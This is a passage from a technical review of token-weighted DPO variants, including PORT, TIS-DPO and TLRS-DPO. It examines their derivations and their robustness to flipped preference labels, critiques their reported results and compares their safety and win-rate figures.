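$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\eta(z)\,\|\nabla\delta_t\|\big]+\frac1\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_w\,\|\,p),$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the data and $p_w$ is the same distribution after weighting. The first term limits the damage from flips, the second penalises uneven weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The problem has the same form as the RLHF objective, so its solution is also an exponential:

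$$w^*\propto\exp\big(-\lambda\,\eta(z)\,\|\nabla\delta_t\|\big).$$

The ideal weight is therefore low where a flip is likely and would do the most damage. It does not depend on whether a flip has happened. Swapping the two responses does not change the size of the gradient or, by an assumption in the derivation, the weight.

### Replacing the gradient with a rank

Developers don't know the flip probabilities, and computing a separate gradient for every token would be very expensive. PORT therefore uses each token's rank. It pools the probabilities of all the tokens in a batch and defines $F$ as the share of them that are lower than the token's own. The weight is

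$$w_t=\gamma\,\exp\big(-c\,(F_{l,t}-F_{w,t})\big),$$

where $F_{w,t}$ and $F_{l,t}$ are the ranks of the $t$-th chosen and rejected tokens. The constants $\gamma$ and $c$ (the paper's $\rho$) are 1.5 and 0.3.

Zhu and colleagues give the example of a pair in which one response begins "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the other "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Suppose the label is flipped, so that "Sydney" is the chosen token. The model gives "Canberra" a higher probability than 90% of the tokens in the batch, and "Sydney" a higher probability than 10%. The gap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the weight is $1.5\,e^{-0.24}=1.18$. With the correct label, the gap would be −0.8 and the weight 1.91. PORT gives this position 38% less weight when the label is wrong, but still trains the model towards "Sydney". The caption of the paper's overview diagram leaves out the minus sign in the exponent,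 which would give the flipped pair the larger weight. This is probably a typo, since the equation in the text fits the method's purpose.

The example works because the model already gives the correct capital a higher probability than "Sydney". If the model favoured "Sydney", PORT would give the correct label the lower weight, a weakness it shares with methods that use the margin to assess labels. Unlike those methods, PORT compares probabilities directly, without the reference model, so its weights already vary at the first training step, when every margin is still zero. Those initial weights depend only on the starting model's probabilities, so an unusual but correct word in a chosen response can get a low weight.

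### Every weight is greater than 1

The gap between two ranks lies between −1 and 1, so PORT's weights lie between 1.11 and 2.02. Every token pair has a larger coefficient than in DPO, although Zhu and colleagues describe the method as suppressing corrupted tokens.

If $c$ were zero, PORT would be DPO with beta multiplied by 1.5. The researchers set beta to 0.1 for all the DPO-based methods, so PORT effectively trains with a beta of about 0.15. Some of its advantage over DPO could come from this larger beta.

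The search for the best constants suggests that $\gamma$ matters at least as much as $c$. Each setting's score was the average gap in log-probability between the better and worse responses on held-out pairs. The setting closest to DPO, with $\gamma$ at 1 and $c$ at 0.1, scored 0.23. Raising $c$ to 0.3 increased the score to 0.26, and also raising $\gamma$ to 1.5 increased it to 0.31. The search did not include a run with $c$ at zero, which would have isolated the effect of the token weights.

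### How well the rank stands in for the ideal weight

Zhu and colleagues compared the rank gap with the ideal quantity, $\eta\,\|\nabla\delta_t\|$, for 8,752 tokens. The correlation was 0.45, so the rank gap accounts for only about 20% of the variation. A more basic problem is that swapping the responses reverses the sign of the rank gap but leaves the ideal quantity unchanged, so a positive correlation on correctly labelled pairs becomes negative when the labels of those pairs are flipped. PORT may still work, but the theory does not explain why. It is better understood as a method that discounts tokens whose probabilities conflict with the label.

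It is also unclear whether tokens with large gradients should get less weight. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found in *ConfPO* that low-probability tokens have the largest gradients. Their method trains only on tokens whose probability is below the average for the response, which are fewer than half of its tokens. Applied to DPO, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.1% to 23.3% for Mistral-7B and from 25.4% to 29.4% for Llama-3-8B. These experiments had no added label flips. The same tokens may well carry most of the useful information when labels are right and also cause most of the harm when labels are wrong.

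Another problem is that PORT matches tokens by position, not by meaning. Take the Apollo 11 pair, counting each word, number or punctuation mark as one token:

| Position | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apollo | Some |
| 5 | 20 | seventies |
| 7 | 1969 | I |
| 9 | Buzz | . |
| 10 | Aldrin | (padding) |

Only position 5 gives a sensible comparison, because both tokens there belong to a date. The weight for "1969" depends on how predictable the word "I" is in the other response. The false claim about Aldrin is matched mostly with padding, which PORT adds to make the responses equally long. Zhu and colleagues define ranks only for real tokens, so their formula doesn't determine the weights at padded positions.

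The theoretical guarantee is limited too. With uniform flips, it doesn't hold early in training. At a flip rate of 30%, if all pairs had the same margin, it would hold only for margins above 0.85. When flips are more common on close pairs, the guarantee requires raters to be less certain than the model's margins imply. In both cases, it covers ideal weights applied lightly, not rank-based weights. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so PORT could still help earlier in training.

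### PORT's results with flipped labels

The first test used AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following dataset, with 30% of labels flipped. A large reward model scored the responses, with the starting model's average set to zero. GPT-4 also compared the responses with those of the starting model. The table gives means and standard deviations over three seeds. The SamS method selects which pairs to train on in each batch.

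| Method | Llama-2-7B, reward | Llama-2-7B, judged win rate | Qwen3-4B, reward | Qwen3-4B, judged win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.66 ± 0.12 | 56.8% ± 0.9 | 2.18 ± 0.11 | 46.3% ± 1.2 |
| rDPO | 3.30 ± 0.13 | 62.1% ± 0.9 | 2.60 ± 0.11 | 50.4% ± 1.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 3.39 ± 0.18 | 61.6% ± 1.0 | 2.69 ± 0.23 | 52.5% ± 0.8 |
| SamS | 3.68 ± 0.11 | 64.8% ± 0.9 | 2.84 ± 0.10 | 53.8% ± 1.1 |
| PORT | 3.82 ± 0.23 | 67.6% ± 1.8 | 2.98 ± 0.16 | 53.6% ± 1.4 |

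PORT is clearly ahead of DPO on both models, but its lead over SamS is much less certain. The difference in reward is 0.14 on each model, which is smaller than PORT's standard deviation, and SamS has a slightly higher win rate on Qwen3-4B. Only PORT's 2.8-point lead in win rate on Llama-2-7B is more than twice its standard error, and three seeds are too few to estimate that error well.

The second test used the harmlessness half of Anthropic's dialogues. A safety classifier judged each model's responses to 100 prompts, and the share it rated safe was:

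| Method | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| SamS | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| PORT | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

When the share of flipped labels rose from 20% to 40%, the DPO model gave seven fewer safe responses and the PORT model gave three fewer. With one response per prompt, each safety rate has a standard error of about five points, so this difference of four responses is weak evidence that PORT declines more slowly. PORT's 15-point lead over DPO at 40% flips is stronger evidence that PORT is safer, but its 5-point lead over Dr. DPO could easily be due to chance.

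GPT-4 also compared the responses to these prompts with the starting model's. At 40% flips, PORT won 65.9% of these comparisons and DPO won 53.4%. The win rates match the safety rates suspiciously closely: Zhu and colleagues report results for ten methods at three flip rates, and any two results with the same safety rate have win rates within 0.1 points of each other. Separate judgements of safety and overall quality should vary more than that on 100 prompts. The paper does not explain the pattern, so the win rates should not count as independent confirmation.

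A safe response can also be useless. In the paper's example, a user asks how to take a sister for a walk by the river and push her in, and PORT's model replies with a long account of its Mother's Day. The classifier labels this reply harmless.

PORT's advantage over DPO was smaller when flips were concentrated on close pairs. At an overall flip rate of 40%, PORT's win rate was 62.5% and DPO's was 53.5%, so PORT's lead fell from 12.5 points to 9. One would expect this from a method that relies on the model's existing preferences, which are least reliable on close pairs.

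The experiments did not compare PORT with any other token-level method. Zhu and colleagues object that TIS-DPO, the closest alternative, needs an external reward model, but TIS-DPO uses models made by training or prompting the same starting model.

### TIS-DPO: weights from two contrasting models

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, estimate how good each token is by comparing two versions of the language model. One version, $\pi^+$, favours good responses and the other, $\pi^-$, favours bad ones. The researchers tried three ways to make them:

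- prompting the same model to be harmless or harmful
- fine-tuning one copy on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones
- training one copy with DPO on the original labels and another with every label reversed

A token's estimated reward is $\log(\pi^+/\pi^-)$, limited to the range from −0.5 to 1.5. Its weight is $e^{\text{reward}}$ in the chosen response and $e^{-\text{reward}}$ in the rejected one, so a token with a reward of 1 gets a weight of 2.72 in the chosen response and 0.37 in the rejected one. TIS-DPO therefore penalises good tokens in rejected responses less, whereas 2D-DPO penalises good sentences more. TIS-DPO also avoids PORT's matching problem, because it weights each response separately.

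With 20% of labels flipped, the share of Llama-2-7B's responses that the safety classifier Llama Guard rated safe changed as follows:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% | 65.2% |
| TIS-DPO, fine-tuned pair | 89.6% | 84.7% |
| TIS-DPO, DPO-trained pair | 96.7% | 93.2% |

The best version of TIS-DPO lost 3.5 points and DPO lost 9.2. This comparison slightly overstates TIS-DPO's advantage, because its score was already close to 100%. Its share of unsafe responses roughly doubled, from 3.3% to 6.8%, while DPO's rose by about a third. Even so, TIS-DPO with flipped labels was far safer than DPO without them.

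Training two extra models roughly triples the computation. To check whether this explained the gain, Liu and colleagues trained DPO for three passes, but its safety rate rose only to 79.8%. The prompt-based version avoids the extra training but reached just 75.9%, barely better than DPO without the additional passes. Even in the best version, the weights are imperfect, since they tend to rise towards the end of long responses, whether chosen or rejected.

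### TLRS-DPO: a penalty on risky tokens

Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, keep the DPO loss and add a penalty on some tokens of the rejected response. A token's risk $r_t$ is its log-ratio if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a token is risky if training has made it more probable. (They also allow a smoother version of this rule.) The method selects tokens whose risk is at least

$$\operatorname{median}(r)+\kappa\,\operatorname{median}\big|r-\operatorname{median}(r)\big|,$$

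where $\kappa$ controls how unusual a token must be. The penalty is the average risk of the selected tokens, and its strength increases during training. This adds less than 5% to the computing time.

With 20% of labels flipped, TLRS-DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell by 2.9%, compared with 5.4% for TIS-DPO and 8.7% for DPO. Without added flips, their win rates were 73.4%, 70.2% and 62.8%, respectively.

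Ji and Wan's explanation for this result is unconvincing. They attribute the robustness to restricting updates to high-risk tokens, but the full DPO loss still updates every token. The added penalty should make a flipped pair more harmful, because it then applies to the better response. If training on other pairs has made that response's good tokens more probable, those are the tokens the method selects. The penalty stops once a token's probability falls back to its level under the reference model, which limits the harm. The penalty may help as regularisation, but the experiment doesn't show that the method finds the tokens that matter in mislabelled pairs.

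Two other token-level methods have been tested less thoroughly with flipped labels. *TokenRatio* (2026) reports that its method stayed close to its original scores when 10% of labels were flipped. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method continued to outperform DPO as label noise increased. This second method weights tokens by combining each token's influence on the model's final prediction with a fixed preference for tokens in the middle of the response.

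### Flipped labels and wrong weights are different errors

All of these robustness tests reverse the labels of whole pairs. A reversed label pushes every token in both responses the wrong way, and a positive token weight can weaken that push but not reverse it. The tests therefore don't show how well the methods handle a false sentence in a correctly labelled response, the problem that motivates weighting parts of a response. They also don't perturb any segment scores, so they can't be compared with the tests of robust 2D-DPO.

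Methods without annotated scores can still weight tokens wrongly, and a few experiments with random weights suggest how much this hurts performance. Yoon and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate was 28.9% when they trained on the tokens their method selected, 27.1% when they trained on all tokens, and 23.3% when they chose the same number of tokens at random. These figures are for a version based on SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. Yang and colleagues found a smaller drop on their reliability measure, from 80.0 with equal weights to 78.0 with random weights, while their full method scored 86.8.

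Random weights were much more harmful in TIS-DPO, where they cut the safety rate to 21%, compared with 74.9% for equal weights. But Liu and colleagues drew them from the range −0.5 to 1.5, so about a quarter would have been negative and trained the model in the wrong direction on those tokens. TIS-DPO's estimated weights are always positive. A more realistic test would keep the labels correct and shuffle some of these weights within each response.
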